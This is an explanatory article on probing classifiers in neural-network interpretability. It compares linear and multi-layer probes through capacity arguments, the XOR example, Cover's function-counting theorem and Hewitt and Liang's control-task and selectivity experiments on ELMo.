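# Linear versus multi-layer probes: capacity, selectivity and the case for simple probes

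## What a probe is and what its accuracy can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text or an image from the numbers inside a neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence, or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well on examples left out of its training, researchers usually count that as evidence that the network represents the property. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers soon applied it to translation systems, sentence encoders and image classifiers, and now use it routinely on large language models.

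Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the network's activations. A multi-layer probe (or MLP probe, for "multi-layer perceptron") is itself a small neural network and can compute much more. This makes its results harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect mostly what the probe learned in its own training and little of what the network computed. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), a November paper on predicting what probes can decode, still reports no consensus, with some researchers advocating simple probes and others advocating whichever probe performs best.

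### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, also called the layer's activation.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token has its own activation at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants. Each token starts as a fixed vector, and each layer adds two updates to it. An attention module produces one update by bringing in information from other positions in the text, and another block produces the second by transforming each position separately. So the word "bank" starts as the same vector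 in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the two vectors become different as the layers add context.

These numbers have no labels, and a researcher learns little from reading them one at a time, because a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. A probe uses the whole vector at once.

### How researchers train and test a probe

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested whether sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, preserve information about tense. They first trained the encoders on other tasks, such as translation. Then they took sentences from a corpus of books, labeled each one past or present according to the verb of its main clause, and ran the sentences through an encoder to get their vectors. They trained a classifier on 100,000 of these vectors to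 predict the label, tuned its settings on 10,000 more, and measured its accuracy on another 10,000. No main-clause verb form occurred in more than one of the three sets, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing a list of verbs.

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters and leaves the network frozen. The network's activations for a given input therefore never change, so a researcher can compute them once and store them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports processing about 100 images a second when running the image classifier ResNet-50 each time, and 6,000 a second when reading saved activations from disk.

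A probe's accuracy means very little without baselines. On the task of predicting the main verb's tense, where guessing would give 50%, a multi-layer probe reached 89.5% accuracy on an encoder trained to translate English into French. But the same encoder with random, untrained weights gave 89.2%, and a plain average of the sentence's word vectors gave 89.1%. These baselines do well because the word vectors that go into the encoder already carry tense, and English sentences tend to stick to one tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. Training made a visible difference on a harder task, sorting sentences by how deeply their grammar is nested. The probe's accuracy there was 51.7% for the translation encoder, 46.2% for the untrained one and 37.1% for the average of word vectors.

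In Belinkov's notation, f is the network, f_l(x) is its activation at layer l on input x, and g is the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted label. The probe's accuracy depends on g, f and the data used to train each, though researchers often report it as a fact about f alone.

Researchers often repeat the procedure at every layer to see where a property appears. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models a text about someone turning around in a room ("Turn to the right by 270 degrees") and asked what that person would see at the end. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer on the activation at the last token of each turning instruction. Probes for the direction and angle of the turn, which the text states outright, were more than 99% accurate in most layers. The direction the person ends up facing was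 harder to decode, since it depends on all the turns so far. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy for this direction rose through the first 20 layers and then fell over the last eight.

### The two formulas

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability for each possible label:

softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per label. Multiplying A by h and adding the constants in b gives each label a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities.

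A probe with one hidden layer puts a step in between:

softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

Here W₁ computes a set of intermediate weighted sums, the hidden units. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, and W₂ combines the results into scores for the labels. The formula omits the probe's constant terms. The "layers" in the name are the probe's layers, and a multi-layer probe normally reads the activations of a single layer of the network.

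Linear and multi-layer probes differ a lot in how many parameters they have. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags and gave the multi-layer ones 1,000 hidden units by default. For activations of 1,024 numbers, the parameter counts are as follows.

| Probe | Weights and constants | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
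| Linear | 45 × 1,024 + 45 | 46,125 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | (1,000 × 1,024 + 1,000) + (45 × 1,000 + 45) | 1,070,045 |

The multi-layer probe has about 23 times as many parameters as the linear one. Parameter count is only a rough guide to a probe's capacity, the range of labelings it can fit, because capacity also depends on the probe's form, regularization and training data. With ten hidden units, a setting Hewitt and Liang also tried, the multi-layer probe would have 10,745 parameters, fewer than the linear one.

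### When the representation loses nothing

The central problem, as Hewitt and Liang explain, is that a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing of the input. If every input has its own distinct activation, then the activation determines the input, and anything computable from the input is also computable from the activation. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn that computation even if the network never did any part of it. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a neural network to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognize objects.

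*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the standard kind of language model, which reads from left to right, any two different prompts produce different activations at their last token, so no information about the prompt is lost. The result holds under mild conditions and with probability one over the random starting weights, and training does not change it. Many researchers had assumed that real networks discard a good deal of information, since several of their components can map different inputs to the same output. The paper also reports around five billion comparisons between pairs of prompts, which found no two identical activations in any model tested. Its algorithm for recovering a prompt from the activations at a single layer reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error.

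So the premise holds for these models, but an ordinary probe has much less to work with than the recovery algorithm. The algorithm has the activations at every position and can run the model on candidate tokens until one matches. A probe typically gets one vector and a set of labeled examples. Some of the differences it would have to detect are also tiny. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were only 0.001 apart. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't limit how many hidden units or training examples a probe would need to find it. The architecture also limits what a probe can recover. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, an activation in a left-to-right model depends only on the tokens up to that position, so no probe on a single word can recover something that depends on the words after it.

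The more capacity and training data a probe has, the less its accuracy shows about what the network itself computed.

### Three things "the model encodes X" can mean

Belinkov observes that early papers took good probe accuracy as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the words. At least three different claims hide in this vocabulary:

- The information is present. Some function, however complicated, recovers X from the activations. (Mutual information measures presence in this sense.)
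- The information is easy to extract. A simple function recovers X, or a probe can learn to recover it from little data.
- The model uses the information. X, as the activations carry it, makes a difference to what the model outputs.

The claim that information is present in a language model's activations is weak, because it holds for nearly anything one could work out from the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a deterministic model's activations contain no information that was absent from the complete input. The remaining questions are how the model represents and organizes that information and whether it uses it.

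Information can be present in a representation even when a probe for it has low accuracy. Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder to compress a sentence so that a second network could reproduce it, which requires keeping the words in some form. They then used a linear probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The probe was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the same encoder before any training. They guessed that the trained encoder stores the words in a complex way that their classifier could not easily read.

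Being easy to extract doesn't show that a model uses a property either. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe read the final layer on trials where the model had given the wrong answer. In one condition, it identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%. The correct answer was often easy to extract from the activations even though the model gave a different one. Probe accuracy cannot settle whether a model uses a property, because the probe's training never involves the model's output. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and check how the output changes.

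### Where the two habits came from

The preference for linear probes goes back to Alain and Bengio, who studied image classifiers and were interested in how easily information could be extracted. They illustrated the idea with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer code. The printout contained more information, but only the photograph would help a person escape in time. Later layers of a network cannot contain more information about an image than the earlier layers that feed them, yet linear probes kept getting better with depth. Across six successive blocks of ResNet-50 with the same output size, the probes' error in naming the object fell from 77% to 51%. Linear probes suited this work because the network's own last layer is a linear classifier, so a probe measures how close each layer is to a form the last layer could use.

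Alain and Bengio compared probes to "thermometers", which take readings at many places without affecting the model. They thought it "premature" to use multi-layer probes. The reason they gave was that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Adding a hidden layer removes that guarantee. The worry that a probe might learn the task on its own became prominent later. Hewitt and Liang, who emphasized this worry, preferred to call probes "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

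Conneau and colleagues instead wanted to know what sentence vectors contain, and they built training sets large enough for multi-layer classifiers "in case the relevant properties are non-linearly encoded". This was a sensible precaution against missing a property, but it made little difference on most of their tasks. On the French translation encoder, the multi-layer probe beat a linear one by more than three percentage points on only three of ten tasks: predicting nesting depth, detecting a replaced word, and detecting that two clauses had been swapped. These tasks arguably required the most subtle knowledge of language.

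In 2019, Hewitt and Liang judged multi-layer probes to be at least as popular as linear ones. In 2026, some authors treat the case for linear probes as standard background. Yang and colleagues make it in a short appendix to their viewpoint study. They argue that a linear probe tests more faithfully what the representation already encodes because it adds few assumptions, whereas a non-linear probe may have enough capacity to solve the task independently. They tried multi-layer probes first, and these were more accurate than linear ones. But the same model performed best with both kinds of probe, and its accuracy rose and fell over the same layers, so the choice of probe hardly affected their comparisons.

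It would matter for a claim about how well a model tracks which way the person is facing. That direction is the sum of the turns so far, and a probe with a hidden layer might be doing some of the adding. Or it might be reading a direction that the model had already computed and stored in a form that no weighted sum can recover. The higher accuracy fits both explanations.

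## What a hidden layer lets a probe compute

The simplest function that a hidden layer can compute but a weighted sum cannot is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a language model reads short statements that begin with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and its activations record two features along separate directions. Feature a is 1 if the speaker is Alice and 0 if it is Bob. Feature b is 1 if the statement contains the word "not" and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher trains a probe to predict a XOR b, which is true when Alice makes a plain statement or Bob makes a negated one, though there is no obvious reason for a model to represent this combination.

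### XOR with two hidden units

However many dimensions the activation has, a linear probe's score depends on these two features only through a sum of the form w₁a + w₂b + c. To get XOR right, the score must be negative when both features are off, positive when either one is on alone, and negative when both are on:

- c < 0
- w₁ + c > 0
- w₂ + c > 0
- w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by detecting that at least one feature is on. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit Minsky and Papert (1969) with the proof that a single unit cannot compute XOR.

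Two hidden units are enough. The probe computes

ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts how many features are on. The second is active only when both are on, so it computes "a and b", and subtracting twice its value from the count gives 0 in that case. In their lecture slides *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse and Ba compute XOR without a hidden layer by adding the product ab to the input as a third coordinate. XOR is then the weighted sum a + b − 2ab, which a linear probe can compute.

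The multi-layer probe scores 100% on this task, although no direction in the activations corresponds to XOR. Its score shows that a and b are both present in the activations, but it isn't evidence that the model combines them, because the probe did that itself.

### Recovering a property after its removal

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, ran into this problem with networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier wanted to know what they represent about a molecule's structure, apart from which elements it contains. To exclude the elements, he fitted an ordinary linear regression on 2,000 small organic molecules, predicting each coordinate of the activation from six numbers (the fractions of five elements and the total atom count). He then subtracted the predictions and probed what was left.

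As a check, he tried to predict average atomic mass from the remainder. Average atomic mass depends only on which elements a molecule contains and in what proportions, so a probe should be unable to predict it. He measured R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, scored between −0.003 and −0.002 on six networks. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

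The subtraction removes only what a weighted sum could use. Suppose molecules have 0, 1, 2 or 3 nitrogen atoms, equally often, and two coordinates of the activation hold the square and the cube of that number. Subtracting the best straight-line prediction from each coordinate leaves these pairs:

| Nitrogen atoms | Left of the square | Left of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.6 |
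| 2 | −1 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.8 |

Neither column has any correlation with the number of atoms, so a linear probe recovers nothing. But all four pairs are different, and a few if-then rules recover the number exactly. (XOR has the same property. If the four cases are equally common, it has zero correlation with a and with b.)

Steier calls the tree scores inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of study. That is right if the question is what remains linearly accessible. But ridge regression's score of zero follows almost automatically from the subtraction, so it doesn't show that the information about elements was gone. The tree scores show that much of it remained, but not that the network represents average atomic mass separately from everything else, because the trees had enough capacity to reconstruct it from nonlinear traces. Steier didn't test multi-layer probes, though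 one with a wide enough hidden layer can approximate the same functions as the trees.

### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

Linear probes have little capacity in two dimensions, but they have much more in the thousands of dimensions typical of activations. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labelings a linear classifier can fit. The result is better known from his 1965 journal article.

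There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels each. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, where d is the number of weights. A classifier with no constant term can then fit exactly

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose d−1)]

of the labelings, where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n.

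 For four points and three weights, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

The proof adds one point at a time. Every labeling the classifier could already fit extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if some boundary separating the old points can also pass through the new one, because a slight tilt then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). Repeating this step gives the formula.

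A linear probe on two binary features, a and b, has three weights, counting the constant term. The four combinations of a and b can be labeled in 16 ways, and the probe can fit 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite. Adding the product ab as a coordinate gives the probe a fourth weight and lets it fit all 16.

If points are in general position, a linear classifier with d weights can fit every labeling of up to d points and exactly half the labelings of 2d points. Cover called 2d, or two patterns per weight, the classifier's separating capacity. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 weights, counting the constant, so it can fit 3,000 such examples even if a researcher labels them by flipping coins. By an approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014), the probe could fit about 98.5% of all labelings of 8,000 examples, half of those of 8,194,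 and only about 1% of those of 8,400. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) similarly describes the linear rule, which fails on XOR in two dimensions, as becoming "a nearly universal classifier" in high dimensions.

With a few thousand examples, then, perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence that a probe has found a real regularity. Accuracy on new examples is much better evidence. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it on one side and some put it on the other. With random labels and no more training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. Even with four training points per dimension, about a third of new points are ambiguous when the number of dimensions is large. Cover deliberately left out the clusters that real categories tend to form. A probe that does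 well on new examples has found some regularity of this kind.

General position is also a strong assumption. It usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. Capacity then depends on how many dimensions the data span. If activations lay in the same 300-dimensional subspace, the separating capacity would be about 600 examples, even if each activation had 4,096 numbers. Cover's figure is therefore an upper limit for real activations, and a probe's capacity may be well below it.

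### What raises and lowers capacity

Widening the hidden layer raises a probe's capacity. Cover's count also applies to a linear classifier that reads fixed nonlinear functions of the input, where d is now the number of functions. A hidden layer of 10,000 units with random, frozen weights provides 10,000 such functions, and training those weights gives the probe still more freedom. The number of functions can grow quickly with the size of the input. For a 4,096-number activation, a quadratic probe that reads every product of two coordinates, the coordinates themselves and a constant has 8,394,753 weights.

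For a yes-or-no property, two hidden units are enough to reproduce any linear probe, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. With many labels, a narrow hidden layer can restrict the probe. For example, a probe with ten hidden units computes its scores for all 45 part-of-speech tags from only ten numbers.

A rank limit gives a linear probe the same bottleneck as a narrow hidden layer. It splits the weight matrix into two thinner ones, so a limit of ten means that the scores for all the labels come from ten weighted sums of the activation. In Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe, that limit cuts the number of parameters from 46,125 to 10,735. A rank limit doesn't change a yes-or-no probe, which needs only one weighted sum.

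Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. This discourages some boundaries but rules none out, because shrinking a linear probe's weights and constant by the same factor leaves its boundary unchanged. A probe needs large weights to confidently separate examples that differ only slightly, and arbitrary labelings often require such separations. Hewitt and Liang measured how much rank limits and weight decay help in practice.

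More training data makes it harder for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels, but it also gives a multi-layer probe more examples from which to learn a rule such as XOR.

### Linear probes that find XORs

The researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even when there is no obvious reason for them to. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this was absurd, and in 2024 he ran almost exactly the Alice experiment described above to try to disprove it.

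He gave Llama-2-13B about 3,000 statements about where cities are, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on the layer 14 activation at the final period. The probes predicted "Alice XOR not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on statements left out of training. The same happened with every other pair of features he tried, including whether a text contained "true" XOR whether it contained "banana".

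Cover's theorem alone can't explain this. Marks had about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, so his probes could have fitted any training labels, but that wouldn't have improved their accuracy on new statements. The small dataset did cause some of his comparison probes to score well below 50%, apparently because a statement could be in the training set while its negation was in the test set. He repeated the work with 10,000 inputs to check for this. Another researcher, testing a different model, got over 90% on "Alice" and on the sentiment of product reviews, but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe that only detects whether at least one of the two features is present also gets 75%, so this result was not evidence of XOR.

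Marks's result weakens one argument for linear probes. A linear probe can't compute XOR from a and b alone, but finding a property with a linear probe doesn't guarantee that the model has any use for it.

Researchers proposed several explanations:

- The model may have computed something close to "a and b". If it stores "first name Michael and last name Jordan" along its own direction, a linear probe can get the XOR from a + b − 2ab. A model has no clear reason to store "Alice and not", but many useful features might each correlate with it slightly, and a probe could add them up. Marks thought this the likeliest explanation, though he found it surprising that it could give near-perfect accuracy.
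- The two features may interfere with each other. If one attention head carries both, it may contribute less to each when both are on. The activation for "both" is then slightly different from the sum of the two separate effects, and any consistent difference gives a linear probe the missing number.
- The model may compute many combinations early on, before it is clear which ones later layers will need. An XOR with "not" could be useful, since negation reverses whether a statement is true. This is harder to believe of "true" and "banana".

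Marks also considered whether the result could be due to chance, since a large network computes many things. He shuffled the model's weights, repeated the probing and concluded that chance did not explain the result. One objection was that a shuffled network is a poor comparison, because training pushes a model toward representations that serve many tasks.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) supports the by-product explanation. Newgas trained a small network with 100 on-off inputs, only three of them on at a time, so that a linear readout could recover the AND of every pair. Each of the 1,000 hidden units responded to a broad mix of inputs. For any pair, the units fell into four groups with different responses, and a weighted sum of the groups could produce XOR or any other logical function of the two inputs. Training only the readout, with the first layer frozen at random values, gave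 a similar pattern. This toy model with clean inputs shows how XORs could become readable, but not that this happens in Llama.

Newgas's example also suggests why the extra XORs may do less harm than Marks feared. If b is always 0 in the training data, a and a XOR b are identical, so a probe for a could learn a XOR b instead and fail once b is 1. In the example, the largest weight needed to read XOR is 40/3, compared with 4 for a single input, so weight decay would usually favor the single input. Newgas notes that some other penalties can reverse this preference.

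No model can make every XOR linearly readable. n independent features can be XORed together in 2^n combinations, and a theorem by Forster implies that reading all of these XORs linearly takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800, more than the 5,120 dimensions in Llama-2-13B.

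## Control tasks and the 2019 selectivity experiments

Cover's count gives an upper limit on the number of labelings a linear probe can fit, but it doesn't measure how much a particular probe would learn by itself from a particular network's activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe twice on the same activations, once to predict a real grammatical property and once to predict randomly assigned labels. They called the second task a control task. No network can have learned the random labels in advance, so any accuracy above chance on them must come from the probe's own training.

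### A control task for part of speech

To build a control task, a researcher draws a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. If the vocabulary is "the", "dogs", "long" and "run" and there are four tags, the draw might make "the" a verb, "dogs" a determiner, "long" a noun and "run" an adjective.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
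| the dogs run | determiner, noun, verb | verb, determiner, adjective |
| the long run | determiner, adjective, noun | verb, noun, adjective |

The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, but its control tag is the same in every sentence. To predict the control tag, a probe has to identify the word from the activation and produce the tag it memorized for that word.

Hewitt and Liang did the same with 45 tags and the vocabulary of a newspaper corpus. They drew the tags in proportion to how often each one really occurs, so a common tag like "singular noun" was also a likely draw. They then defined a probe's selectivity:

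selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task. Selectivity is measured for one kind of probe on one representation, and it can be negative. It is not the share of the accuracy that the network contributed. A probe that could have memorized labels for thousands of words may still have read the real tags from the activations, but if its selectivity is low, its accuracy is only weak evidence that it did.

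The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses an invented language with three parts of speech to show how a probe's accuracy can mislead. The network's representation separates the words into only two classes, but it also encodes each word's identity. A probe can then memorize which words belong to the third part of speech and predict all three accurately, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the network distinguishes all three.

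### Structure, randomness and the ceiling

A control task needs two properties. The first is structure, meaning that a token's label depends only on its word type. If each token got its own random label instead, nothing a probe learned in training would help it on new sentences, and every probe would score at chance. Such labels can show how much a classifier can fit in training, as in Cover's count, but not how much of what it memorized it can apply to new text.

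The other property is randomness, meaning that the researcher draws each word type's label independently. Otherwise the labels might follow a pattern that the network already represents, for example if all the animals got the same label. With independent draws, the label of "dogs" doesn't help predict the label of "cats", so the probe has to memorize each word's label separately. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task like this hardly resembles natural language, since a simple lookup table solves it best.

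The same method works for things other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), which studies Llama and Qwen models, assigns a random label to each position in a model's written reasoning, so its control probes can succeed only by recovering the position an activation came from.

Even a perfect memorizer cannot reach 100% on a control task, because it can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data. The ceiling is the share of test tokens whose words were in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest. *TnT* (Brants, 2000) reports that 2.9% of test tokens in the same newspaper corpus were words absent from the training portion. That puts the ceiling at roughly 97%, though Brants split the corpus differently.

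### A control task for sentence structure

The other task concerned grammatical relations between words. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its parent. In "the dogs run", "the" attaches to "dogs" and "dogs" attaches to "run", the root. The probe had to pick each word's parent from all the words in the sentence.

Random labels are harder to define here, because the possible answers are positions, and a short sentence has no twentieth word. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word type one of three behaviors with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Suppose the draws are "last" for "the", "itself" for "dogs" and "first" for "run":

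| Word | Real parent | Behavior drawn | Control parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | dogs | attach to last | run |
| dogs | run | attach to itself | dogs |
| run | none (root) | attach to first | the |

Hewitt and Liang scored each attachment separately and left out the root. Neither the control attachments nor the probe's predictions on the real task have to form a tree.

The dependency control task is easier than the part-of-speech one in one respect, because a probe has to memorize one of only three behaviors for each word instead of one of 45 tags, and random guessing succeeds about a third of the time. The selectivity of a part-of-speech probe is therefore not comparable with that of a dependency probe.

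### The network, the corpus and the probes

The activations came from ELMo, a language model then widely used as a source of word representations and described in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). Its first layer computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone. Two further layers read the sentence in both directions, and each gives every word 512 numbers from the forward reading and 512 from the backward one. These layers' activations can therefore reflect the words that come after a given word as well as those before it, unlike the activations of a left-to-right model. The main experiments used the first of these two layers because earlier work had found it the most useful for other tasks.

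The experiments used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated for grammar. The training set has 39,832 sentences and 950,028 words, according to Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which reused the data to measure the same task in bits. Hewitt and Liang reported accuracy on a development set of 1,700 sentences and 40,117 words.

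For part of speech, the 2019 experiments compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A dependency probe has to compare two words, so the experiments used a bilinear probe in place of the linear one. It scores a possible parent by multiplying each number in one word's activation by each number in the other's and taking a weighted sum of the products. With 1,024 numbers per word, this requires 1,048,576 weights, one per product, so the bilinear probe is much larger than a linear part-of-speech probe despite its simple form. The multi-layer dependency probes joined the two activations into one long vector and computed a score from it.

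### Results with default settings

By default, the probes had no dropout or weight decay and used all the training data. The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which gives percentage points.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
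| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points, or about 40 of 40,117 words. It raised control-task accuracy by 21.6 points, or about 8,700 words, to within a few points of the ceiling. The hidden layer mainly helped the probe memorize, which would not have been clear from part-of-speech accuracy alone.

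The linear probe also memorized a lot, giving the right arbitrary tag to 71.2% of word tokens. One reason is that accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, so a probe can score well by memorizing the most frequent words. Linear probes are simple only relative to multi-layer ones, and Hewitt and Liang stressed that linear and bilinear probes have a significant capacity for memorization.

On dependency edges, a hidden layer made a real difference to accuracy. It reduced the error rate from 11.0% to 7.7%, and a second hidden layer brought it down to 6.1%. But the probe with one hidden layer was slightly better at attaching words at random than at attaching them correctly. So its higher score is weak evidence that ELMo encodes syntax in a form the bilinear probe can't read. (The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a default selectivity of 16.7, but its table of results lists that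 figure under dropout.)

### Which limits on capacity worked

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make each probe worse at the control task without making it worse at the real one. They limited the hidden layer or the rank of the weight matrix, applied weight decay, cut the training data, stopped training early, and tried dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. These are the settings they picked by hand:

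| Task | Probe | Limit | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

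Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity most clearly. On part of speech, going from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the probe's real accuracy by 0.1 points and its control accuracy by 12.2 points. A plausible reason is that the real tags follow general patterns shared by many words, which ten units can capture. Arbitrary tags have no such patterns, so the probe must distinguish thousands of individual words, and ten units leave little room for that. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual hidden layers of several hundred or a thousand units were far larger than necessary.

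The paper gives this setting as 10 hidden units in the caption of its results table but as 45 in the text. With 10 units, the probe is about as large as the rank-10 linear probe, whose control accuracy was 64.0%. With 45 units, it is slightly larger than the unrestricted linear probe, whose control accuracy was 71.2%. The probe with a hidden layer had a control accuracy of 80.6%, so in either case it memorized considerably more than a linear probe of almost the same size.

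Cutting the training data to 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging. The idea is that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize a vocabulary. Part of the gain is automatic, however, because a probe cannot memorize words missing from its training sentences, which lowers the ceiling on control accuracy. On dependency edge prediction, using less data badly hurt accuracy on the real task as well.

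Weight decay improved selectivity on both tasks, most of all on dependency edges, but only at the right strength, which a researcher could not have known beforehand. Hewitt and Liang describe finding a selective multi-layer probe as "non-trivial". Early stopping had little effect on part-of-speech tagging but helped the multi-layer probes on dependency edges.

Dropout was the most popular of these methods at the time, and it did not reliably make multi-layer probes more selective. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Both probes became slightly better at the control task. Researchers use dropout to stop a classifier from fitting patterns that occur only in its training data. The structure requirement guarantees that the link between a word and its control tag also holds in new data, so there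 is no particular reason to expect dropout to suppress it. The identity of a word is probably also spread over many of the 1,024 numbers, in which case a probe can still recognize the word when some of them are zero.

Dropout did make the simpler probes more selective, raising selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear probe and from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe. The bilinear probe's accuracy on the real task also rose, from 89.0% to 90.4%. The hand-picked bilinear setting was only 0.6 points more accurate than dropout and had a selectivity of just 7.9, so the paper's claim that the hand-picked settings beat dropout in all cases is wrong for this probe.

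### Company names that look like plurals

The linear and multi-layer part-of-speech probes had nearly equal accuracy but made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, and compared which tags each kind confused. The multi-layer probes did better mostly at telling adjectives from nouns in front of another noun. In "rental equipment", for example, the treebank labels "rental" as an adjective, but the linear probes labeled it as a noun.

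The multi-layer probes did worse on proper nouns that end in "s". They often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." and the company name "Dataproducts" as plural proper nouns, though both are tagged singular in the treebank. Linear probes made this mistake much less often.

Hewitt and Liang hypothesized that the multi-layer probe combines separate signals that the word looks plural and that it is a proper noun into "plural proper noun", which a linear probe would be less able to do. If so, the mistake comes from the probe making its own distinction, which doesn't match what the network represents.

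They did not test the hypothesis, and it can't be quite right, because "plural and proper" is an AND, which a linear probe can compute from two clean features, unlike XOR. For the hidden layer to matter, the signals would have to be messier, perhaps with the plural marker showing up differently in names than in ordinary nouns. The error pattern is still evidence that two probes with almost the same accuracy can rely on different information.

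### Two layers and an untrained network

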